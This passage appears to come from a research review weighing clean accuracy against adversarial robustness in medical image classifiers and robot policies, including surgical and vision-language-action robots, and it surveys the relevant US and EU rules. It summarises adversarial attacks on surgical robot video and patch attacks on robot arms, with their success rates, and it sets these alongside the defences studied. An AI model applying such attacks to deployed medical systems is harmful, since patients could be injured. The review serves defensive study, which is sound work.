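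These class-by-class results come from everyday photographs and an artificial problem, but Han and colleagues saw something similar with pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of their X-rays. Their adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia than the standard network. Han and colleagues suspect that there were too few cases to learn from. Adversarial training may have the same effect on other rare diseases, especially those that are also hard to recognise.

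As in breast screening, such a loss would barely change overall accuracy, so a developer would have to measure sensitivity for each disease separately, which takes a lot of data. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a test set of 10,000 would include only 100 who have it, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

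## How much performance robust training costs a robot

A robot's policy chooses many movements in a row, so researchers usually judge it by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. In studies of robot arms, robust training has lowered this rate by anywhere from almost nothing to 60 percentage points. The largest loss occurred in an experiment with a surgical robot, and the smallest occurred in simulations of general-purpose arms.

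### A robot that follows people

The first warning came from Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. They programmed a four-wheeled robot to follow a person at a distance of about a metre. One network sorted camera images into three kinds of gesture: start, stop and neither. They trained it in the ordinary way and with adversarial training at two very small budgets, then tried each version in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask:

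| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Misread gestures that switched the robot on or off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 |

A misread gesture counted as a mistake only if it switched the robot on or off, which may be why the 5.6-point loss at 1/255 caused no additional mistakes. At 2/255, a change far too small for a person to see, the robot made nine times as many mistakes.

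A second network chose one of seven movements from a laser scan of distances in 541 directions. Lechner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forwards into an obstacle, so they generalised adversarial training. The inner search no longer covers a small neighbourhood around each training example. It covers a whole set D of dangerous situations, such as every scan with something less than 20 cm ahead, for which z is a safe response. Training then minimises

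average over (x, y) of L(θ, x, y) + λ · average over D of [ max over x in D of L(θ, x, z) ]

The weight λ plays the same role as β in TRADES. The team calculated an upper limit on the loss instead of searching for the worst case with an attack. If that limit is low enough, the network provably won't drive forwards in any of the situations covered.

With the standard network, the robot completed all seven test scenarios. It completed five with the mildest safety rule, which applied when at least three neighbouring laser beams met something within 20 cm. It completed four when a single beam was enough to trigger the rule, and none with a slightly broader version of that single-beam rule. However, an attacker could make the standard network drive the robot forwards with a large object 10 cm ahead, while the three networks with safety rules were immune to this attack.

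Lechner and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training tends to push errors out of the protected situations and into others nearby. Consistent with this, the robot trained under the two milder rules failed only while driving forwards, in places such as a narrow hallway, where obstacles are always close.

An easier solution for this robot would be a line of ordinary code that blocks forward movement whenever a beam measures less than 20 cm, leaving the accurate network unchanged. But nobody can write such a simple rule for recognising a bile duct in a camera image.

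### Larger networks and newer training methods

In 2022 Lechner and colleagues checked whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They tested 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers and improved forms of adversarial training.

In the first task, networks steered a simulated car from camera images. Each model drove 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in its training data, and 200 in autumn and at night. Most of the standard models completed all 200 familiar runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training hurt the larger networks and transformers less than the basic network, but no model drove safely after training with the larger budgets. It also worsened driving in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

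The second task was gesture recognition again. ResNet50, a widely used image network, lost 25 points of clean accuracy when the team trained it at 4/255, but the largest transformer did much better:

| Network | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 1/255 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet50 | 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
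| Small transformer | None | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | None | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer, with weight perturbation | 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Some robust accuracies are higher than the clean ones, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. The team measured clean accuracy on 459 new photographs chosen to resemble real use, and robust accuracy on held-out images from the original collection, which were probably easier.

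The last row is the best evidence that a robot's network can be both accurate on clean images and robust. Robust training didn't lower the large transformer's clean accuracy, although the small transformer with ordinary training was still 5 points more accurate. Size alone wasn't enough to achieve this; the network also needed weight perturbation, which also disturbs its parameters during training. Without it, the same transformer trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 47.2%. Two ResNets larger than ResNet50 fell to 41.7%, about what a network would score by predicting "neither" every time.

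The third task repeated the laser experiment with networks of up to 5.7 million parameters, 16 times as many as the original. The larger networks raised accuracy by a few points, but no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% that the physical robot seemed to need. Lechner and colleagues judged that the harm from adversarial training was about ten times larger than the improvements from the new techniques. They hoped that even larger transformers, combined with better training, might close the gap entirely.

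### Attacks on a surgical robot

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of such attacks on surgical policies. The team used a research version of the da Vinci robot to perform two tasks on phantoms, which are artificial models of tissue. In debridement, which simulates removing dead tissue from a wound, the robot picked a piece of foam off the phantom and dropped it into a container. In suturing, it pushed a needle through the edge of an artificial wound. The team trained three types of policy on 80 demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing. Two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, work from images and joint positions. The third, π₀, is a large general-purpose model that also takes written instructions.

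The attacker in this study alters the video on its way across a network, as might happen when the surgeon and patient are in different places. All three attacks require the policy's weights. The first also uses the training data and adds the same faint pattern to every frame. The second needs access to the live video and makes a new alteration for each frame. The third needs both the training data and the live video, and its alterations look like changes in lighting. These are the average success rates of the three policies when the attacker simply tried to disrupt the task:

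| | Debridement | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered video | 83% | 60% |
| Random noise | 77% | 57% |
| Fixed pattern | 37% | 20% |
| New alteration for each frame | 0% | 0% |
| Lighting-like alteration | 0% | 0% |

Random noise had little effect, so the failures came from the design of the alterations and not just from lower image quality. Jin and colleagues also tried to push the robot in a direction the attacker chose. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 72% to 11%, a drop of 61 percentage points that they report as a 61% reduction. The study included 620 physical trials.

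Steering the robot was harder than disrupting it. The fixed pattern and the frame-by-frame attack barely moved the targeted joint in the intended direction, and sometimes moved it the other way. The lighting-like attack worked better, but it shifted each debridement movement by only 2% to 5% and each suturing movement by less than 1%. These shifts added up over successive movements and took the instrument off course.

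### What the defences cost

Jin and colleagues tested two defences, both on the ACT policy and the debridement task. One was TRADES. The other was JPEG compression, which stores each frame the way an ordinary photo file does and discards some of its fine detail. It needs no retraining. Each figure is the number of successes in ten attempts:

| | No attack | Fixed pattern | New alteration for each frame | Lighting-like alteration |
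|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| JPEG compression | – | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| TRADES | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

TRADES cut the robot's success rate from 90% to 30% when there was no attack, mostly because the robot no longer grasped precisely. With TRADES, the robot succeeded two more times under one attack and no more often under another. It did worse against the fixed pattern than it did with no defence, so a hospital that expected only this attack would have no reason to use TRADES, however common the attack was.

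JPEG compression did better than TRADES against the first two attacks and no better against the third, but the paper doesn't report how it performed without an attack. An attacker who expected the compression could probably design alterations that survive it.

With only ten attempts per condition, the TRADES policy's true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If both policies were equally good, a gap as large as nine successes to three would arise only about 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Jin and colleagues tried β at 1, 3 and 6 and kept 1 because the higher values made the policy even worse. A value below 1 might have reduced performance less.

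The experiment also favoured the attacker by allowing access to the policy's weights, which companies may keep private. The team tested only part of what an attacker could do without them. On suturing, lighting-like alterations made with ACT's weights still disrupted π₀, but alterations made for debridement had only a limited effect on suturing. An attacker might therefore succeed without the exact policy but would probably need data from the same task. A digital signature on each frame would still expose any of these changes.

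The trials used phantoms, and even without an attack the policies failed in 28% of attempts, so none was close to being ready for patients. The results can't show how much performance a policy good enough to use would lose from robust training.

### How quickly people notice

A supervising surgeon could stop the robot if its movements looked wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this informally with nine students from their laboratory who hadn't worked on the project. The students watched recordings of debridement under attack and pressed a key when they noticed anything unusual:

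| Attack | Average time to notice | Average deviation from the normal path |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6.3 seconds | 11.7 mm |
| New alteration for each frame | 1.8 seconds | 12.1 mm |
| Lighting-like alteration | 5.2 seconds | 43.4 mm |

The students noticed the frame-by-frame attack soonest because computing it visibly slowed the video. They tended to react to the other two attacks only after the gripper had drifted away or missed the foam. In an abdomen, a deviation of 12 mm could injure a blood vessel. An experienced surgeon might recognise a bad movement sooner than a student. But the students knew to look for something wrong, and a surgeon who has come to trust the robot could react more slowly because of automation bias.

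### Smaller losses in large pretrained policies

Several newer studies found that robust training reduces a robot's performance very little. They used vision-language-action models such as π₀ and OpenVLA, which developers train on large collections of images, text and robot recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. Most tests took place in LIBERO, a simulation with four sets of ten tasks for a robot arm.

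The attacks in these studies place a conspicuous patch in the camera's view. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defended OpenVLA by retraining only its visual encoder, the part that converts images into numbers for the rest of the model. The encoder was trained to give the same output for a patched image as the original encoder gave for the unaltered one. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to attend to the objects that matter for the task instead of the patch. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Xu and colleagues' defence to a newer version of OpenVLA.

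| Defence | Success without attack, before and after | Success under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder, OpenVLA | 74.7% → 73.3% | 0% → 34.2% |
| Retrained encoder and attention, OpenVLA | 76.8% → 76.5% | 0% → 71.4% |
| Retrained encoder, newer OpenVLA, long tasks only | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 43.8% |

These losses are far smaller than the 60-point loss in the surgical experiment. One likely reason is that a patch covers only about 5% of the image. A policy can learn to ignore a conspicuous patch and still use all the fine detail elsewhere, but to resist small changes to every pixel, it has to give up some of that detail.

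The protection also weakens when the attacker changes the patch. In the last row, the defended policy succeeded in 85.2% of attempts against patches designed for the undefended version, but in only 43.8% once the attacker redesigned them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the defence in the first row against a different kind of patch, the robot failed 96.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also copied defences learned on some tasks to policies trained for others, which saves retraining. When there was no attack, this lowered the newer OpenVLA's success rate by less than one percentage point, but it lowered π₀'s success rate on long tasks from 81.0% to 75.8%.

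Both 2026 studies repeated their attacks on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per condition. Retraining the encoder and attention raised average success under attack from 23% to 65%, and the copied defences raised it from 20.3% to 45.8%. Neither study ran the defended policies on the real arm without a patch, so neither measured how the defences affect the arm's performance in ordinary use.

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to repeating the surgical defence. They trained π₀ with an objective modelled on TRADES, and its success rate in LIBERO fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. On a real arm, every version of the policy completed all undisturbed attempts. But they tested the policy mainly against noise, blur, distracting objects and similar disturbances, not against images altered by a strong attack. Like some of the medical classifiers, it may therefore have kept nearly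 all its performance because it gained little robustness.

Guo and colleagues also started from a large pretrained model, but Jin and colleagues applied TRADES only to the smaller ACT policy. Applying TRADES to π₀ on the surgical tasks would show how much the pretraining matters. Lechner and colleagues hope that larger models will close the gap, and the same experiment would test whether they do so in surgery.

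### Why movement may suffer more than classification

One explanation is that errors accumulate as the robot drifts from the situations in its demonstrations. Guo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the errors of a policy trained only on a fixed set of demonstrations can grow with the square of the task's length. If the robot can practise and learn to correct itself, the errors grow only in proportion to the length.

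The square comes from adding up the steps that each mistake spoils. Suppose that a task has T steps, that the chance of a first mistake at any step is e, and that the robot never recovers. A mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, one at the second step spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore slightly less than e × T(T + 1)/2. If the robot recovers at once, it is only e × T:

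| Chance of a mistake per step | Recovery | Bad steps out of 20 | Bad steps out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Never | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 2% | Never | 3.7 | 12.8 |

If robust training raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 2%, a classifier makes one more error per 100 images. The same increase gives a robot that can't recover from mistakes more than five additional bad steps in a 40-step task. Real robots fall between these two cases, and SRT-H's training data included demonstrations of recovery that were meant to bring it closer to the first row.

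Jin and colleagues saw small errors in Diffusion Policy accumulate under attack until the robot missed the foam or snapped the needle, and *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes the same pattern in other disturbed robots, especially on long tasks. Nobody has directly tested whether accumulating errors also explain why robust training lowers performance when there is no attack. If they do, performance should fall most on long tasks. The defence of Xu and colleagues lowered performance by 0.9 points on the long tasks in LIBERO but by 3.8 and 5.3 points on two of the other three sets, while robust training of π₀ lowered it slightly more on long tasks than on shorter ones.

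Small datasets are another possible cause. The surgical policies were trained on at most 100 demonstrations per task, and the original gesture network was trained on 1,825 images. Xu and colleagues suggest that visual encoders learn the robot arm's appearance too closely because robot datasets are small, which would explain why their adversarial patches often look like robot arms. Their hypothesis concerns vulnerability to attack, not the loss in ordinary use.

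Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data on one real task. Raising the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 increased the standard policy's success under disturbances from 37.5% to 65.0%. Every policy already succeeded in all undisturbed attempts, so the experiment can't show whether more data reduces the performance lost to robust training. Evidence from image classifiers on this question is mixed.

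The third explanation is that grasping needs fine visual detail. The edge of a piece of foam or tissue may differ from its background by only a few brightness steps, and a network trained to ignore changes of that size may locate the edge incorrectly. A classifier can often tolerate some loss of detail, because its label stays correct when its confidence falls from 95% to 70%, but a policy outputs a movement, so even a small change in the output puts the gripper in a slightly different place.

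The imprecise grasping that Jin and colleagues saw after TRADES training fits this explanation, but they didn't test it. Zhang and colleagues' defence includes a term that keeps the retrained encoder's output close to the original's. When they removed this term, failures on unaltered images in one set of tasks rose from 14.4% to 31.6%, which supports part of the explanation. Robust training can therefore damage visual information that a policy needs for ordinary work, and developers can prevent much of that damage, at least when the attack is a patch.

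## Whether robustness to attack helps with ordinary variation

The break-even calculation assumes that robust training reduces accuracy on ordinary images and helps only under attack. But ordinary images also vary, because a hospital may buy a new scanner, a patient may move during a scan, or software may compress the image before the classifier receives it. If adversarial training also made classifiers more reliable on these images, patients would benefit even without an attack, and supporters of clean accuracy would lose their main argument. If it made classifiers less reliable, the training would do more harm than tests on familiar images suggest.

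### Attacks and distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference, not caused by an attacker, between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The changes a new scanner makes to images can be much larger than an attacker's, though they don't target the network's weaknesses. For example, halving an image's contrast around mid-grey lowers a pixel's brightness from 228 to 178, a change of 50 steps, while an attack budget of 4/255 allows only 4. A network that withstands every attack within that budget may therefore still fail on the low-contrast image, and one that fails under attack may work well on it.

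Siedel and colleagues, who study the safety of machinery, treat attacks mainly as a security problem and measure only resistance to random disturbances.

### Robust models on corrupted medical images

The best evidence that adversarial training helps with ordinary variation comes from Mouton and colleagues. They used five image collections, containing tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound images. The networks they trained on nonrobust features alone did better than chance on all five.

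They also did the reverse and used TRADES, with β at 5 and a budget of 4/255, to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. Under AutoAttack, these networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while the standard networks fell to almost zero. Finally, they tested all the networks on versions of the test images with noise, blur, changed contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions. For two collections, they give exact figures:

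| Images | Standard network, ordinary images | Robust network, ordinary images | Standard network, corrupted images | Robust network, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across the five collections, but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in most of them. The exception was pneumonia, where the robust network was not the best on corrupted X-rays and even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore survive ordinary noise and blur.

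Which network a hospital should prefer depends on how many of its images look like the corrupted ones. The break-even condition applies here too, with corrupted images in place of attacked ones. If z is the accuracy lost on ordinary images, g the accuracy gained on corrupted ones and q the share of corrupted images, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

q > z/(z + g)

On the tissue slides, the robust network loses 12.47 points on clean images (z) and gains 20.89 on corrupted ones (g), so it is better overall if more than 37% of images are corrupted. For the retinal scans, the threshold is 24%. Both shares would be high for a well-run hospital, but corruption at these rates is much more plausible than attacks at similar rates.

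Mouton and colleagues used small images and only one type of network, and they tested artificial corruptions rather than real differences between hospitals. They also didn't compare the robust networks with standard ones trained directly on corrupted images, which might have handled the corruptions just as well.

### Why noise and new scenes give different results

In Lechner and colleagues' driving experiments, adversarial training instead made driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation that could reconcile the two results. Any image is mathematically a sum of wave patterns. The broad waves carry gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and the fine waves carry detail from one pixel to the next. Noise and blur mainly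 affect the fine waves, while fog and changes in contrast mainly affect the broad ones.

Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The standard network was sensitive to all but the broadest waves. Adversarial training made a network much more resistant to fine waves but less resistant to the broadest ones. When they added noise containing only the broadest waves, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network. They also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe change in contrast.

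Pixel noise resembles the small changes that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, so the training helps with noise too. Nightfall changes brightness and colour across the whole scene, and a network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on those broad patterns. This explanation fits the driving results, although Lechner and colleagues didn't test it. It also suggests that the averages in the medical experiment could hide a loss on contrast behind large gains on noise and blur.

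Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of low and high frequencies as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. But its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on misleading clues. *Noise Injection* (2025) warns that medical classifiers tend to learn "shortcuts", features specific to one source of images that don't carry over to other hospitals. Suppose one hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in the training data and prints a bright marker on its X-rays. The marker then helps predict pneumonia in the training data but not at other hospitals. Suppose also that the disease changes pixels by 10 brightness steps and the marker changes them by 200. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can remove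 80% of the disease's signal but only 4% of the marker's, so adversarial training favours the marker.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on misleading features. For attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, this happens only if the misleading feature is larger in scale than the real one. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that adversarial training can also reduce this reliance. In the paper's artificial data, it did so when the misleading feature was only moderately correlated with the label, and even when the correlation was very strong if the real feature was easy enough to learn. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts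 the data contain therefore can't predict whether adversarial training will help at a new hospital.

### Tests on real hospitals and scanners

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested this on a real difference between hospitals. They trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and then tested them on images from a fifth. Two of the networks had adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, one on a mixture of ordinary and PGD-altered images and the other with TRADES:

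| Test | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar hospitals, no attack | 97.5% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| Fifth hospital, no attack | 93.6% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Fifth hospital, under AutoAttack | 0.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

Adversarial training helped at the new hospital only when the networks were attacked. Without attacks, the robust networks were two to three points less accurate there, but this loss is uncertain because results varied by about two points between training runs. They were also less accurate at the familiar hospitals, so without attacks they would be the worse choice for any mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because differences between the hospitals' images resemble small changes to pixels. On four collections of non-medical images, robust training lowered accuracy in unfamiliar settings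 by 5 to 19 points, usually more than it did in familiar ones.

This contrasts with the 21-point gain on corrupted tissue slides. One reason may be that the artificial corruptions were much harsher than a change of hospital. They lowered the standard network's accuracy from 89% to 25%, whereas the switch to the fifth hospital lowered it by only four points.

A change of scanner can do more damage. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on images from others. The average AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They attribute the smaller fall for CT to its being more standardised. In the worst case, the AUC of a network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines fell from 0.791 to 0.505, hardly better than guessing. Adding random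 noise to the training images did not help with other scanners. *Noise Injection* presents such noise as an improvement for small collections of COVID-19 X-rays, so the effect may depend on the data. Neither study tested adversarial training, but Guo and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that resistance to pixel noise carries over to new scanners.

Artificial corruptions are also a poor guide to which classifiers will cope with a real change of scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual changes in performance for 18 pneumonia classifiers. They tested five simple alterations, such as blur and higher contrast, and the best of these gave a correlation of only 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if another scanner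 had taken it, keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. These images gave a correlation of 0.93. On mammograms the correlation was lower, at 0.69, but the simple alterations again did worse, predicting almost no loss of performance where real scanners caused a substantial one.

Redrawn images of this kind would test Mouton and colleagues' robust networks better than noise and blur would. But making them requires a generative model trained on images from the new scanner, so a hospital can't use them to prepare for equipment that nobody has used yet.

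### Training on ordinary variation directly

A developer who expects a particular kind of variation can include it in the training data. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* compared this approach with adversarial training on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. The test images had artificially high contrast. Ultrasound networks were also tested on images with artificially low contrast, which can occur when someone presses the probe too hard. On X-rays and ultrasound, adversarially trained networks remained sensitive to these changes, as the explanation of Yin and colleagues would predict. Networks trained on images with altered contrast performed better, but their test was easy because it used the same kind of change as their training.

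The study also combined the two methods by training each network on attacked images while keeping its predictions consistent across ordinary, attacked and contrast-changed versions. On X-rays, the network trained with both methods handled changed contrast well and was only 3 to 5 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one under strong attacks. On ultrasound, it lost some clean accuracy. The combination makes sense for a developer who must prepare for both attacks and new equipment, though the benefit on new equipment comes from the contrast training.

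Some evidence suggests that direct training also works on real differences. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that looks for a classifier's weaknesses and recommends changes to its training images. Retraining a classifier this way improved results on both simulated changes and real images from the unfamiliar hospital in the five-hospital collection that Alhamoud and colleagues used. Preparing for random variation need not lower clean accuracy. Siedel and colleagues found that training on mild random noise slightly raised it on CIFAR-10.

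### Foundation models and disturbed images

Many newer medical systems start from foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models with 40 kinds of simulated disturbance, including streaks from metal implants in CT scans and uneven staining of tissue slides. When the models outlined organs or lesions, nine of the 15 most harmful disturbances were specific to medicine, so a test with only general noise and blur would miss many of the worst ones.

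How developers adapted the models strongly affected their robustness. LoRA is a popular method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In models adapted this way, disturbance reduced the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining all the parameters took more computation, but it nearly halved this loss, to 0.025, and also gave the highest accuracy on clean images. On the separate task of locating a structure described in words, scores fell from 65.4% to 22.3% for MedGemma, a medical vision-language model adapted with LoRA.

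When the models answered questions about images without further training, the one that was most accurate on clean images lost the most accuracy when images were disturbed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions correctly on clean images, but disturbances lowered this by 36.1 points, to about 31%. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost only about 6 points. Gemini would still give more correct answers overall unless disturbances affected more than about 56% of images. Both models are at least a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

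### Mismatched patient records

The data that accompany an image can also vary. Farazi and Bithi (2026), in *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs*, trained networks to classify fractures from 1,493 X-rays along with the patient's age and sex, the type of bone and the side of the body. This information improves the diagnosis when it is correct but can mislead the network if it belongs to another patient.

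Farazi and Bithi therefore added a consistency check. The network estimates from the X-ray which bone it shows, and the less probable the recorded bone seems, the less the record influences the diagnosis. They measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the classes equally, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Network | Correct records | Records shuffled between patients | Wrong bone in every record |
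|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 0.601 | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| With the check | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.566 |

The network without the consistency check scored higher on clean data, but its score fell almost three times as much when the records belonged to other patients. An even simpler network had the best score on correct records, 0.603, but the table of results for mismatched records doesn't include it. Farazi and Bithi recommend the simple network where records are reliable and the consistency check where they may not be.

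Their figures support the check less strongly than this advice suggests. The check lowers the score by 0.017 with correct records and raises it by 0.020 with shuffled ones, so it helps overall only if more than roughly 46% of records belong to the wrong patient. When only the bone was wrong, the network with the check fell less from its score with correct records but still scored slightly lower than the network without it. The check also weakens correct information, because the network gave the correct bone an average probability of only about 0.41 to 0.53. A better estimate of the bone could reduce that loss, and a hospital might accept some loss if errors caused by mismatched records were especially harmful. Farazi and Bithi trained the networks with the check from only one random starting point, so the small differences may not recur with others.

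### What "clean" should mean in a hospital

An image that nobody has tampered with can still differ from the training images. *CoDA* (2026) points out that medical images can change during scanning, reconstruction and export while remaining usable for diagnosis. Several mild changes in a row can expose weaknesses that tests of a single change miss.

A hospital should therefore measure clean accuracy on untampered images from the scanners, sites and patients it serves, in realistic proportions. It should leave out images so poor that a radiologist would order a new scan. It should also report accuracy separately for each scanner, because a good average could hide a failure like the one on prostate MRI. Developers often lack such results. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic AI, fewer than 6% of which included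 tests on outside data.

Under this definition, z in the break-even condition is the accuracy a robust model loses across the hospital's whole range of ordinary images. If the robust model gains enough on unfamiliar scanners, z could be zero or negative, and the hospital should then choose it even if it expects no attacks. The five-hospital test did not show such a gain, because the robust networks lost accuracy at both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. A fair comparison would also require training the standard model on the variation the hospital expects, since ordinary contrast changes could produce the same improvement as adversarial training more easily.

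## Choosing a model: legal requirements, limits on accuracy loss and worked cases

Manufacturers need a regulator's permission to sell most diagnostic software and surgical robots, but as of December 2026, neither American nor European rules set a minimum robust accuracy for medical AI or prioritize either clean accuracy or robustness. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness and justify their choice.

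### American requirements

The main American document on the subject is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device that uses AI, and the FDA says it also covers the device's design, development, deployment and maintenance. The draft recommends testing performance on data kept separate from the training data and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. It lists evasion, in which altered inputs cause wrong answers, among the security threats to AI. FDA guidance isn't binding even in its final form, but federal law does require makers of internet-connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

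A classifier that fails under every white-box attack might do poorly on the FDA's cybersecurity criteria, which are ease of exploitation and severity of harm. But the manufacturer could respond by signing images or restricting access to the model, and might not have to retrain it.

American rules also affect how quickly a manufacturer can switch models. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can describe future changes to its AI and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company could try to include a robust version of its classifier in such a plan, to use if attacks appear. That would shorten the delay that makes it risky to start with the accurate model and switch later.

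### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law deals with adversarial examples directly. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and requires their instructions to state their accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). Medical devices that use AI count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

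The Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its wording, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. A manufacturer could therefore probably comply by keeping attackers away from the images or detecting altered ones, without making the classifier itself robust to adversarial examples.

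Nobody has yet defined an appropriate level of accuracy or robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Article 15*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, so that work could still produce a minimum figure.

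Article 15 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028 (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Parliament says the date was moved so that standards and support measures would be ready first. Manufacturers still have to follow the EU's medical device rules, which already cover software performance and security.

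A system on the market before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing an accurate classifier sold in 2027 with a robust one in 2029 might therefore bring the product under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The requirements may change again before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the AI Act because product law protects people at least as well. Article 15 is among the provisions it can limit. Team-NB, an association of bodies that assess medical devices, notes that the Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main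 framework. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps that proposal.

### Three decision rules

Since the law leaves the balance open, a manufacturer needs its own rule for choosing. Suppose a developer has trained three versions of a classifier, with these invented results:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overall accuracy if attackers alter 1% of images |
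|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Mildly robust | 93.5% | 40% | 93.0% |
| Strongly robust | 88.0% | 55% | 87.7% |

A developer who wants the fewest errors on average, counts all errors equally and expects attackers to alter 1% of images would choose the standard version. One who thinks every image might be attacked, and wants the fewest errors if that happens, would choose the strongly robust version. One who wants as much robustness as possible without losing more than 2 points of clean accuracy would choose the mildly robust version.

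To state these rules exactly, let A_j be the clean accuracy of version j and r_j its accuracy on attacked inputs. As in the break-even calculation, p is the share of inputs that attackers alter, and c_n and c_a are the costs of an error on an ordinary and an attacked input. The expected cost per input is

C_j(p) = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A_j) + c_a p(1 − r_j)

The developer then chooses:

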